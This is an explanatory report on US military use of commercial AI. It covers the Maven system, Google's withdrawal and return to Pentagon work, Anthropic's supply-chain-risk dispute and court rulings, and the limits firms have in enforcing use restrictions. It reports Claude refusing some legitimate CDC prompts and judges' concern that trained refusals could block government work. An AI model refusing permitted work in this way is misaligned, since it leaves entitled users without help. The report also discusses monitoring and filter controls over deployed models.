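Every US combatant command now uses the Maven Smart System, which combines data from drones, satellites, intercepted signals and other sources. Language models, including Anthropic's Claude, have been speeding up the work around it. In September 2026 a senior Pentagon official said the number of users had grown from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000, largely because of the war with Iran. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). That total does not show how many strikes were accurate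 or how many would have happened without Maven.

Maven is no longer used only for targeting. Stanley has said that it also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*), and that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" other data systems (Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October (Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*), and Poland signed a contract for it at the end of November (Adamowski (2026), in *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*).

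Palantir's 2024 contract to expand access to Maven was worth up to $480 million over five years, according to Fortune (2024), and in 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling to more than $1 billion. Some reports cite $13 billion, but they disagree on whether this refers to Palantir's investment or the size of the whole programme.

### How Google came back

Google's return to military work began with cloud computing. Around the time it left Maven, it also dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth about $10 billion, reportedly because of ethical concerns about military AI. In December 2022 it won a share of the $9 billion successor contract, along with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Its 2018 principles allowed this because they restricted certain uses of AI but did not bar the military as a customer.

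In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance. It instead promised "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, as quoted by the Jersey Evening Post (2025). In Google's *Responsible AI*, James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, explained the change by arguing that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that there was a global competition to lead in it, and that democracies should lead. They also wrote that Google would consider whether a project needed "bespoke research and development" or used general-purpose technology that was already widely available.

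Changes in technology explain part of the revision, but not why Google dropped the ban. Google's AI in 2018 was a set of specialised tools, and one could reasonably ask what each was for. A general-purpose model like Gemini can summarise a meeting or help plan a raid, but its developer can still ban particular uses.

Google then moved quickly. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a Gemini-based AI platform for its staff. In March 2026 Google supplied AI agents for the Pentagon's three million personnel on unclassified systems, and the two were already discussing classified ones.

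On April 27, more than 600 employees asked Pichai to refuse, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). More than 20 were directors, senior directors or vice presidents. They argued that Google could not see how the military used its models on classified networks, so the only safe course was to reject all classified work. They also wanted Google to disclose its defence contracts and set up a standing ethics board that included employees (Quartz, 2026). The next day Google confirmed that it had agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement included wording against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but this wording gave Google no veto. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* dates the agreement to April 27. If that is right, the employees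 were probably too late to change anything.

### Why staff pressure worked in 2018 and failed in 2026

The 2018 protest drew about 4,000 signatures and a dozen resignations, while the 2026 protest had drawn about 1,000 signatures by May. The 2018 demand was also easier to grant, because Google could meet it by letting a small contract expire, without breaking its word to the Pentagon. In 2026, staff wanted Google to turn down a whole category of work that management had spent years preparing to win.

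Employees had also lost some power. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that layoffs had made workers across the industry less able to organise. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, said Google had since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. A DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the Pentagon deal because the company had never clearly told them. Technology firms had also learned to put government work in separate units and hire veterans for them, so fewer objectors had to work on it.

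OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, and the government had punished Anthropic for refusing them. Google's managers could now argue that refusing would achieve little and might bring a severe penalty. In 2018 the government had complained about Google but not punished it.

The threat of punishment cannot fully explain Google's return to military work, because Google removed its pledge a year before the government acted against Anthropic. Management had probably already decided that it wanted military business, and Anthropic's penalty then made it harder for anyone inside Google to argue against it. In 2018, Google still had no settled policy, so staff had much more influence over its undecided managers. Walker later described leaving Maven as pressing "the reset button" until the company had worked out its principles.

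### The drone-swarm contest

Google still refused one project in 2026. In January the Pentagon launched a $100 million contest for technology that would let commanders direct swarms of autonomous drones by voice. Current systems generally limit an operator to one drone, while the new software would let one person manoeuvre a whole fleet, according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*. Google submitted one of the successful entries but told the government on February 11 that it was withdrawing. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing", according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*.

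This was a partial refusal, and it fits the test that Google published in 2025. A voice-control system for drone swarms is custom military work, while Gemini is a general-purpose product. The distinction keeps Google's engineers from designing weapons, but it limits the military much less, because the Pentagon may use Gemini for any lawful purpose and other AI companies stayed in the contest.

The government does not seem to have penalised Google for withdrawing, and Google signed the classified agreement within three months. Google had only declined to build something new, without a public argument, whereas Anthropic had tried to restrict what the Pentagon did with a model it already used. This made Google's refusal safe, but also nearly useless as an example to others. Nobody outside learned of it until Bloomberg's report on April 28, and even then Google did not publicly state an ethical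 objection.

### Was leaving worth it?

One argument for Google's exit is that its staff did not have to build the targeting system that US forces used in Ukraine and Iran, though software they had already written stayed in use until 2020. The exit also did Google little lasting harm, since it was back in the Pentagon's cloud business within four years.

Google's exit also had some influence on the Pentagon. According to the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom, officials worried in a June 2018 internal memo that they had "stumbled unprepared" into a contest for public opinion. More than a dozen defence firms had offered to take over the work, but officials feared losing the best AI engineers. The Pentagon asked an advisory board of technology experts to draw up ethical principles for military AI. It also paused an internal discussion about making clearer to weapons engineers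 that its policy allowed autonomy. These results were modest, but Dow's exit from napalm and Telenor's from Myanmar achieved less.

Google's AI principles gave critics a written standard to hold the company to, and Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned it when it dropped the pledge. Google's main rivals did not follow its example. Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, said in 2018 that the country would be in trouble if big technology firms turned their backs on the Defense Department, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also promised the military its best technology.

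The case against the exit is that Google gave up any say over Maven when its views counted most. In late 2018 Joshua Marcuse, who managed the Pentagon's ethics review, said that engineers "have to choose to work with us" and that the department owed them a meaningful, verifiable commitment. Google could have asked for that commitment in its next contract, such as a rule requiring a person to check every detection before a strike. Instead it left, and seven years later it dropped the standard that was supposed to justify leaving. By the time Google returned to classified work, the Pentagon had several other suppliers and was insisting on "all lawful uses".

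This criticism is convincing about the pledge, which Google wrote itself and could drop whenever management wanted. Changing a contract term would at least have required the Pentagon's agreement, and a law would also have bound Google's rivals.

The criticism is weaker when applied to Maven itself. If Maven's founders always wanted a targeting system, a ban on targeting would have defeated their purpose, much as the Medical Committee's proposed condition would have defeated the purpose of napalm. Google might have obtained a milder rule on human checks, but it would have had trouble finding out whether officers followed it. Microsoft and Amazon took on the image-recognition work, with no public sign that either obtained limits on how the military used it.

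## What happened when Anthropic kept two limits on military use?

Unlike Google in 2018, Anthropic got limits into its military terms, and the Pentagon used its models on those terms for about two years. The dispute began in late 2025, when the Pentagon decided to stop accepting the limits. Two lawsuits then made much of the private correspondence public, so this partial refusal is unusually well documented.

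### Two years on Anthropic's terms

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. Most of this history comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts.

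Anthropic gave the military a looser usage policy than it gave its commercial customers. The policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could choose a target and strike it with no person involved. Both bans were only contract terms, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on the military's systems.

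At the time, the Pentagon did not treat the bans as a danger. After 18 months of vetting, its security agency cleared Anthropic to support Top Secret projects. In July 2025, the Pentagon's AI office awarded the firm a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. In August, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government, agreed to offer Claude Gov to all three branches. Anthropic told the court that, outside the talks over the limits, its government customers had only praised Claude.

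It is hard to tell what the bans achieved in those two years, because the military may not yet have wanted to use Claude for either purpose. If so, the Pentagon gave up nothing by agreeing to them.

### From negotiation to ultimatum

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two bans.

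On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy with a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". In it, he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. After that, any concession to Anthropic would have been an exception to his own order, and other suppliers could have asked for the same.

Negotiations continued anyway. Between December 4 and March 4, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Lin described the exchange as respectful throughout. Amodei offered more than once to help the military move off Claude if the Pentagon decided Anthropic was the wrong supplier.

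The argument also became public. In January Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, even in democracies, and in February he discussed those limits with the *New York Times*. News reports described the talks, citing unnamed people familiar with them. They also quoted Hegseth as saying that the Pentagon would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

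Hegseth and Amodei met on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the firm's concerns "understandable". But he said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns or would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and keep it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency.

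Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put defence orders first, to declare Anthropic essential to national security and make it supply Claude without the restrictions. He never did, so no court has had to decide whether the act could force a company to supply a product without its usual terms. Lin later pointed out that the two threats were inconsistent, since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other as indispensable.

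On February 26 Amodei said publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The government's response came in stages:

- **February 27, 3:47 p.m.** More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order to every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it had six months to phase it out.

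- **About an hour later.** Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. Anthropic was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

- **March 2.** Michael, who was still negotiating with Amodei, signed a four-page memorandum explaining why the company was a risk.

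- **March 3.** Hegseth signed the designation under one law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, and made a separate determination under another, 41 U.S.C. § 4713. Anthropic received letters about both the next day. According to Anthropic (2026), in its appeal brief, it did not receive the § 4713 determination itself until March 19.

- **March 5.** The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days, or by about September 1.

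Michael was still trying to make a deal. On the morning of March 4, after reading Amodei's latest draft, he wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The Pentagon's case and Anthropic's case

The Pentagon described the dispute as being about who commands the armed forces. Hegseth wrote that Anthropic's real aim was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He said the Pentagon must have unrestricted access for every lawful purpose, and that the president and the American people, not "unelected tech executives", should decide what the armed forces do. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, called an early court ruling in the government's favour "a resounding victory for military readiness" in a post that the Pentagon passed on to Fox News.

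In his memorandum, Michael also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation, which would leave the military running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He wrote that trust fell and the risk grew as Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for a part in approving operations, used the negotiations for publicity and became hostile in the press. He said the risk grew further when, during active military operations, Anthropic's leaders questioned a use of Claude that its contract allowed.

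The last two complaints about Anthropic's conduct inside the relationship look weaker when examined closely. Michael's evidence that the company wanted a part in approving operations was a December 4 meeting at which its leaders said the Pentagon could call them in real time to request an exception to one of the bans. Anthropic had offered this as a way to soften the limits, but to an officer in the middle of an operation, having to phone a company for permission would feel like a veto. The complaint that Anthropic had questioned an operation was based on a remark that an unnamed executive at the company made to a software contractor. Before the government acted, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

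In his February 26 statement, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He defended the limit on lethal autonomous warfare by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for it and that a mistake could be grave. He defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might gather more about Americans than its user intended. The company also said that removing the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

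The reliability argument fits a partial refusal better than the surveillance argument does. It concerns what Claude can do, which Anthropic knows better than the Pentagon does, and it could stop applying as models improve. The surveillance argument concerns gaps in the law, and the Pentagon could fairly reply that Congress should fill them.

Anthropic also believed that the government was punishing it for its politics. In an internal memo that the news site *The Information* published on March 4, Amodei reportedly told staff that the administration disliked the company because it had not supported Trump, had backed AI regulation and had kept its red lines. He called the safeguards in OpenAI's new Pentagon agreement "safety theater". The government later cited the memo in court, although it became public after Hegseth had signed the designation.

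### Two laws against tampering

Congress wrote both laws to keep compromised technology out of government systems. Nobody had used either against an American company in a dispute over contract terms. As of September 2026, Anthropic was the only American company to have been designated a supply-chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

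| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (2010) | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | The defence secretary | The head of an agency |
| Whose conduct it covers | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| The risk | Sabotage, malicious functions or other ways to "subvert" a national security system | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data or other ways to "manipulate" information technology |
| Notice to the supplier | The law does not require any in advance | Before the decision, or as soon as practicable afterwards if the need is urgent |
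| Less drastic measures | The secretary must find that none is reasonably available and explain this to Congress | The agency head must find that none is reasonably available |
| Court that ruled | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Result | Struck down, August 27, 2026 | Upheld 2 to 1, September 25, 2026 |

Anthropic filed two cases in separate courts on March 9 because Congress sent challenges under § 4713 straight to the D.C. Circuit. On March 26, Lin blocked the § 3252 designation, the president's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors while the California case went on. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the § 4713 exclusion. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military gets AI during a war, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's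 *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The Pentagon could then exclude Anthropic, while civilian agencies were free to use Claude.

### Why Lin found retaliation

Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. She relied heavily on the officials' own words. Trump had called the company's staff "Leftwing nut jobs", and Hegseth had accused it of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal". Even in his formal memorandum, Michael had tied the rising risk to the company's conduct in the press. Anthropic's two limits had been in force for two years, and no one at the Pentagon had recorded a concern about the supply chain in that time. The penalties came the day after Amodei's public statement.

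She also found that the government's technical argument had failed. Anthropic gave detailed evidence that it cannot access, change or switch off a model once the military has it, and the government offered nothing to contradict this. The government then argued instead that the real danger was a future version with hidden flaws, but the Pentagon tests each new version and decides whether to install it. The government's lawyers also accepted that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other firm's, so the only difference was "trust".

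Lin held that § 3252 is aimed at covert acts by enemies, and that a supplier who openly insists on a contract term is not acting covertly and is not an enemy. Hegseth also skipped required steps. He gave Congress no account of less drastic measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael, although Pentagon rules assign it to the under secretary for intelligence. No law allowed the ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic, as the government conceded. Lin also ruled that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted.

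Anthropic won only part of its case. Lin rejected its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she dismissed claims against several agencies that had done little or nothing. She also stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a risk. He relied more on what Anthropic builds into Claude before delivery than on what the company might do afterward. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a set of principles and to refuse certain tasks, such as making biological weapons. Anthropic's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The dispute over the overseas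 operation then left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

Katsas and Lin described some of the same events. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that Claude refused some of its prompts. Lin noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, that Anthropic had helped fix the problem, and that nobody at the CDC seemed to suspect malice. Katsas thought such refusals showed that Anthropic's values could interfere with government work, which would probably worry a general even if the company meant well.

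The difference in wording between the laws helps explain the results. One law requires "an adversary", so a judge will look for hostility. The other covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product, which could include a well-meaning supplier whose model refuses an order. In its later petition, Anthropic objected that the majority's rule gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of "hostility or bad motive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), an article on a blog about AI incidents.

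The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Katsas held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. The timing gives him some support, because Hegseth made his threat in a private meeting on February 24, two days before Amodei's statement, and tied it to the "all lawful uses" clause. Lin answered that nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the talks became public in January and February.

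Both courts could be right about different measures. A refused contract term is a plausible reason for the Pentagon to stop buying Claude and to keep it out of contractors' military work, which is roughly what § 4713 allows. It is a poor reason to make the Treasury stop using Claude, or to bar defence contractors from buying it for unrelated business. Those broader measures are much easier to explain as punishment, and only Lin was reviewing them.

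The courts also differed on notice. Lin relied on an August 18 ruling by the D.C. Circuit itself, which held that the government should have heard from Hesai before labelling it a Chinese military company. Five weeks later, Katsas found that prompt notice after the fact was enough for Anthropic. Section 4713 lets an agency delay notice for urgent national security reasons, but the government's six-month phase-out makes the urgency hard to believe. The most likely defence is that the military could not replace Claude immediately in wartime. That is a reason for a long handover, but hardly for denying the company a hearing.

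### The dissent and the pending appeals

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the oral argument in May she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Katsas and Rao had stressed how unpredictable AI is, and Rao called the model "a fundamental black box". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* describes Henderson as arguing in her dissent that Anthropic did fall within the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. This is presumably a slip for "did not", since the majority held that it did. If so, her view was close to Lin's, that open disagreement over a contract is not the kind of threat these laws address.

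Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13. Besides the argument about unchecked power, it said that the secretary had skipped the notice Congress required and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's. CCIA, a technology trade association, criticised the ruling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for widening what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaving contractors uncertain.

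The court had not ruled on the request by November 20. That day, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, and even a rehearing could end in the same result.

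In the California case, the government appealed Lin's March order to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The court paused the case in April to wait for the D.C. Circuit, and the appeal was still open in October. It may matter less now that Lin has issued a final judgment, which Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected the government to appeal as well.

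### What Anthropic lost

Civilian agencies began cutting off Claude within hours of Trump's post. The GSA suspended Anthropic's models on the platform it runs for other agencies, and the government's personnel office blocked access. The Treasury, the State Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission followed. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended its access, and the agency that oversees nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders to Anthropic. Most of the harm to legitimate users came from the government's order, because Anthropic had been willing to keep serving all of them.

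One Anthropic partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. Defence contractors reviewed their use of Claude, and many looked for ways to stop using it. Trade associations told Lin that their members had lost contracts and feared the same treatment.

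Anthropic's finance chief forecast that if all the penalties stood, the company would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026. Lin's March order stopped most of the penalties after four weeks. The Pentagon agreement that Anthropic had risked by refusing was worth at most $200 million over two years, far less than the forecast losses.

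The government told Lin that Anthropic had suffered little, citing reports of growing revenue in April and June and a rise in the company's value. Lin gave this little weight because her order had already suspended the penalties. The growth shows that the dispute did not ruin the company, but it is not evidence that refusing the Pentagon attracted customers. Demand for AI was growing anyway, and neither side gave the court good enough data to isolate the effect of the dispute.

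It is unclear whether Anthropic lost its military contracts quickly. According to the Clearinghouse's summary of the D.C. case, the Pentagon cancelled them, but the government told Lin over the summer that it had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts. The simplest explanation is that the Pentagon ordered Claude's removal and let the contracts run down.

### What the military kept and what it replaced

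The Pentagon kept using Claude after declaring it a danger. It planned to finish moving classified work to replacements from xAI, OpenAI and Google only by October, and part of the move took place during the war with Iran. All three companies had accepted the Pentagon's terms by the end of April.

Nothing in Lin's order shows that the Pentagon has since used another company's model for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. This is only weak evidence that it has not, because the case was about Anthropic's treatment and such uses would probably be secret. Anthropic's refusal kept its own model out of both uses, at least on paper, but the Pentagon still seems to have a supplier that might allow them.

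The government also kept working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model with strong cybersecurity skills. On April 7, less than two weeks after Lin's first order, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, an effort to use Mythos to find and fix weaknesses in important software. The company briefed senior officials before releasing the model externally and later gave government partners access. On April 17, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together. According to news reports cited in the case, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun to use Mythos, and the White House budget office was preparing rules for other agencies.

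The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so if those reports are right, one part of the department was adopting an Anthropic model while another was removing Claude as a security risk. Lin treated the cooperation as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. A more charitable explanation is that they judged Mythos useful enough to accept the risk in a defensive role. Either way, Anthropic still had something the government wanted. But the cooperation does not show that the company could again set terms for military use, because it is unclear what limits, if any, it placed on the government's use of Mythos.

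### A failed refusal or a forced exit?

The main evidence that a forced exit cut the refusal short is Michael's email of March 4. If a deal really was "very close", the two sides might have found language that both could accept, and the public designation made that much harder. Lin thought it plausible that the government would have made a quiet deal after punishing Anthropic in public. But she did not describe the final draft, so it is unclear which side had made concessions. If a deal was close because Anthropic had given way on the substance, it would not count as a success for partial refusal.

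A stronger argument is that the refusal was already failing. The Pentagon had made "any lawful use" a general rule in January, other suppliers were ready to accept it, and Hegseth told Anthropic so directly. Even without the designation, the Pentagon could lawfully have let the agreement lapse and bought from someone else. Lin would have allowed that, and Anthropic had offered to help with the switch. Winning both lawsuits would protect Anthropic from punishment but would not restore a military contract containing the two bans.

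The limits probably worked until the Pentagon changed its rules and then failed in negotiation, and the government added penalties that went far beyond replacing a supplier. Only the failed negotiation is much help in judging partial refusal as a strategy. The penalties show how this administration treated a company that refused in public. Google had quietly withdrawn from the drone-swarm contest two weeks earlier without facing similar penalties. The government denies that publicity made the difference. It told Lin that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without telling the press. If so, quiet refusals are not safe either.

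A voluntary full exit in January might have spared Anthropic the designation, since the company would no longer have been in the Pentagon's systems or arguing about the terms for staying. It would also have ended any chance of a deal. But the government might not have let Anthropic leave. Hegseth had raised the Defense Production Act as a way to make the company supply Claude, and when Trump ordered agencies to stop using it, he threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during the phase-out. The government wanted to end the relationship, but for at least a few months it also wanted to decide when Anthropic could leave.

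## Can an AI firm see and stop a forbidden use once the military has its model?

Anthropic kept two use restrictions in its military terms for about two years without being able to check whether the military followed them. Its lawsuits produced the most detailed public record so far of how much an AI firm can see and do after its model enters military systems, and in Anthropic's case that was almost nothing. OpenAI says it obtained much stronger controls in 2026, while Google seems to have accepted weak ones.

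A firm has six main ways to enforce its limits on how a customer uses its model. It can write them into the contract, train the model to refuse, add filters that block requests, monitor usage, run the model on servers it controls, and put its own staff on the project. It may use several of these at once with an ordinary business customer. A classified network has no link to the internet and admits only people with security clearances, so some of these controls stop working there and the customer takes over others.

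### Contract terms

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon were "purely contractual". Anthropic's part in deploying Claude ended when it handed the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. After that, it could not read users' prompts or "access, alter, or shut down" the model.

A contract term stops a forbidden use only if the customer obeys it, or if the firm learns of a breach and can respond. Anthropic was unlikely to learn of a breach, and its possible responses were weak. Ending the contract would not have switched off the copies the military already had. Anthropic could have withheld the next version or sued, but a court might have found it hard to examine evidence that the government kept secret.

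Contract terms still apply on a classified network, at least on paper, and they can influence people who read them. A contractor who doubts whether a use is allowed can cite them. Something like this may have happened after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026. According to news reports that Anthropic submitted to the court, described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the company raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the operation. Anthropic could not see the prompts, so it presumably heard about the use from the contractor or the press.

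The company suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and there is no sign that anyone stopped using Claude because of the question. But Emil Michael cited it as a reason to doubt whether the software would keep working. If a supplier can enforce its terms only by asking questions, then asking them may seriously damage the military's trust in it.

### Limits trained into the model

An AI firm can train a model to refuse certain requests wherever it runs. The refusals come from the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, so every copy has them and they work without a connection to the firm. No other control is as easy to keep when a model moves to a classified network. But when a model refuses a request on such a network, the firm does not learn that anyone made it, because the model sends no report back.

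The D.C. Circuit noted that the principles Anthropic trains into Claude include respect for privacy and political freedom. These principles might make Claude refuse some crude requests to spy on Americans.

They are a poor way to enforce the two bans, though, because whether a use is forbidden usually depends on facts outside the prompt. A request to sort intercepted messages can look the same whether foreign soldiers or American citizens wrote them. Surveillance becomes "mass" surveillance when there are many requests, and a model that handles each one separately cannot count them. Autonomous weapons raise a similar problem. The D.C. Circuit described a system that identifies a target, decides that the conditions for attacking it are met, and launches a strike. A model that does only the first step cannot detect whether a person or another program will act on its answer.

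Trained limits can also interfere with legitimate work, which was one of the D.C. Circuit's concerns. Claude refused some of the CDC's prompts in 2025, possibly because Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons were too cautious for an agency that has good reasons to ask about dangerous germs.

It is unclear whether training caused the CDC's problem, because the agency was using the commercial version of Claude, which also has filters. Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem promptly, but Lin found that changing a Claude model requires training a replacement. The quick fix therefore suggests that Anthropic adjusted a filter or moved the agency to another version. If so, the incident is weaker evidence about Claude Gov, the military's version, than the D.C. Circuit's account implies, because Claude Gov had no filters that could block anything.

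The military can also reject a version of Claude because of its trained limits. Before the Pentagon approves a new version, it and the cloud providers test the model on prompts that imitate real tasks and compare the answers with earlier results and with human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. If a trained limit blocks work the military wants, the testers will probably notice, and the Pentagon can refuse the version or ask for a more compliant one.

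*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document, released after The Intercept sued for it, in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was an early draft, that it rejected the clause on refusal rates, and that the signed contract does not contain it.

There are reasons to doubt this. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. OpenAI and the government had also both signed a paper on February 6 agreeing to a version with the same number. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. A Pentagon official blamed "stray voltage or wires crossing". Whichever version the two sides signed, the episode shows that the Pentagon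 treats a model's refusals as a term to negotiate.

### Filters and usage monitoring

A filter is a separate program that checks requests or answers and can block them. It's more flexible than training because the firm can change it without building a new model. The firm can also set it differently for each customer, for example to let a disease laboratory ask questions that are blocked for anonymous users. Commercial versions of Claude have safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes step in.

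Claude Gov had only part of this system. A monitoring program scored prompts for risk and recorded the scores, but it could not block a request or change the model's behaviour. Anthropic could not see the scores.

Monitoring's one advantage over training and filters is that it can reveal patterns. A log of a million similar requests about phone calls would be much better evidence of mass surveillance than any single prompt. Microsoft tracked how much storage an Israeli intelligence unit used, but its first review found no wrongdoing, partly because it had promised not to look at the content. Anthropic could not see even usage totals. The risk scores might help an inspector or a congressional committee, but there is no public sign that either has asked for them.

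On a classified network, the usefulness of a filter or log depends largely on who runs it. A filter that the military runs can catch careless users, but it cannot enforce a limit that military leaders want to ignore, because they can switch it off.

### The firm's servers and the firm's people

A firm that runs the model itself has the most control. It can inspect requests, change the filters and, as a last resort, cut the customer off, as Microsoft did to the Israeli unit. Anthropic did not have this power over Claude Gov because others operated the model it supplied.

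OpenAI says it kept some of this control. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), it describes a "cloud-only deployment" with safety systems that it runs itself, and says it can independently verify that nobody crosses its limits. It also says it will not put its models on "edge devices", meaning computers in the field, such as those on a drone.

Cloud-only deployment may give OpenAI less oversight than the phrase suggests. It rules out putting a copy of the model on a drone, but a classified cloud consists of separate data centres that ordinary company staff cannot enter or log in to. In its statement, OpenAI does not explain who owns the servers, what information about use reaches its managers or whether it could shut the service down during an operation.

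OpenAI also argues that its deployment cannot power fully autonomous weapons, because they would need a model running on the device. This is reasonable for a drone that has to keep working when the enemy jams its radio. It is less convincing for a missile battery or command centre with a reliable connection, where a model in a distant data centre could choose targets and pass them to a launcher.

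The remaining safeguard is the firm's own staff. OpenAI says that engineers with security clearances will work alongside the government and that cleared safety researchers will also be involved. They could learn information that no filter could detect, such as why an office wants a list of names. They can also work on a classified network and object in person before a use begins.

But they see only what the military shows them, and the government decides who keeps a clearance. A cleared engineer who discovers a forbidden use might also break the law by describing it to a chief executive who lacks the clearance. Microsoft's 2026 review found a version of this problem among its employees with foreign clearances. Cleared engineers are also responsible for making the system useful. Sophia Goodfriend, a military technology researcher, said in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts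 Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) that the contracts had company engineers "working in lockstep" with the department on surveillance and targeting. Engineers in that position may be slow to report their own project.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

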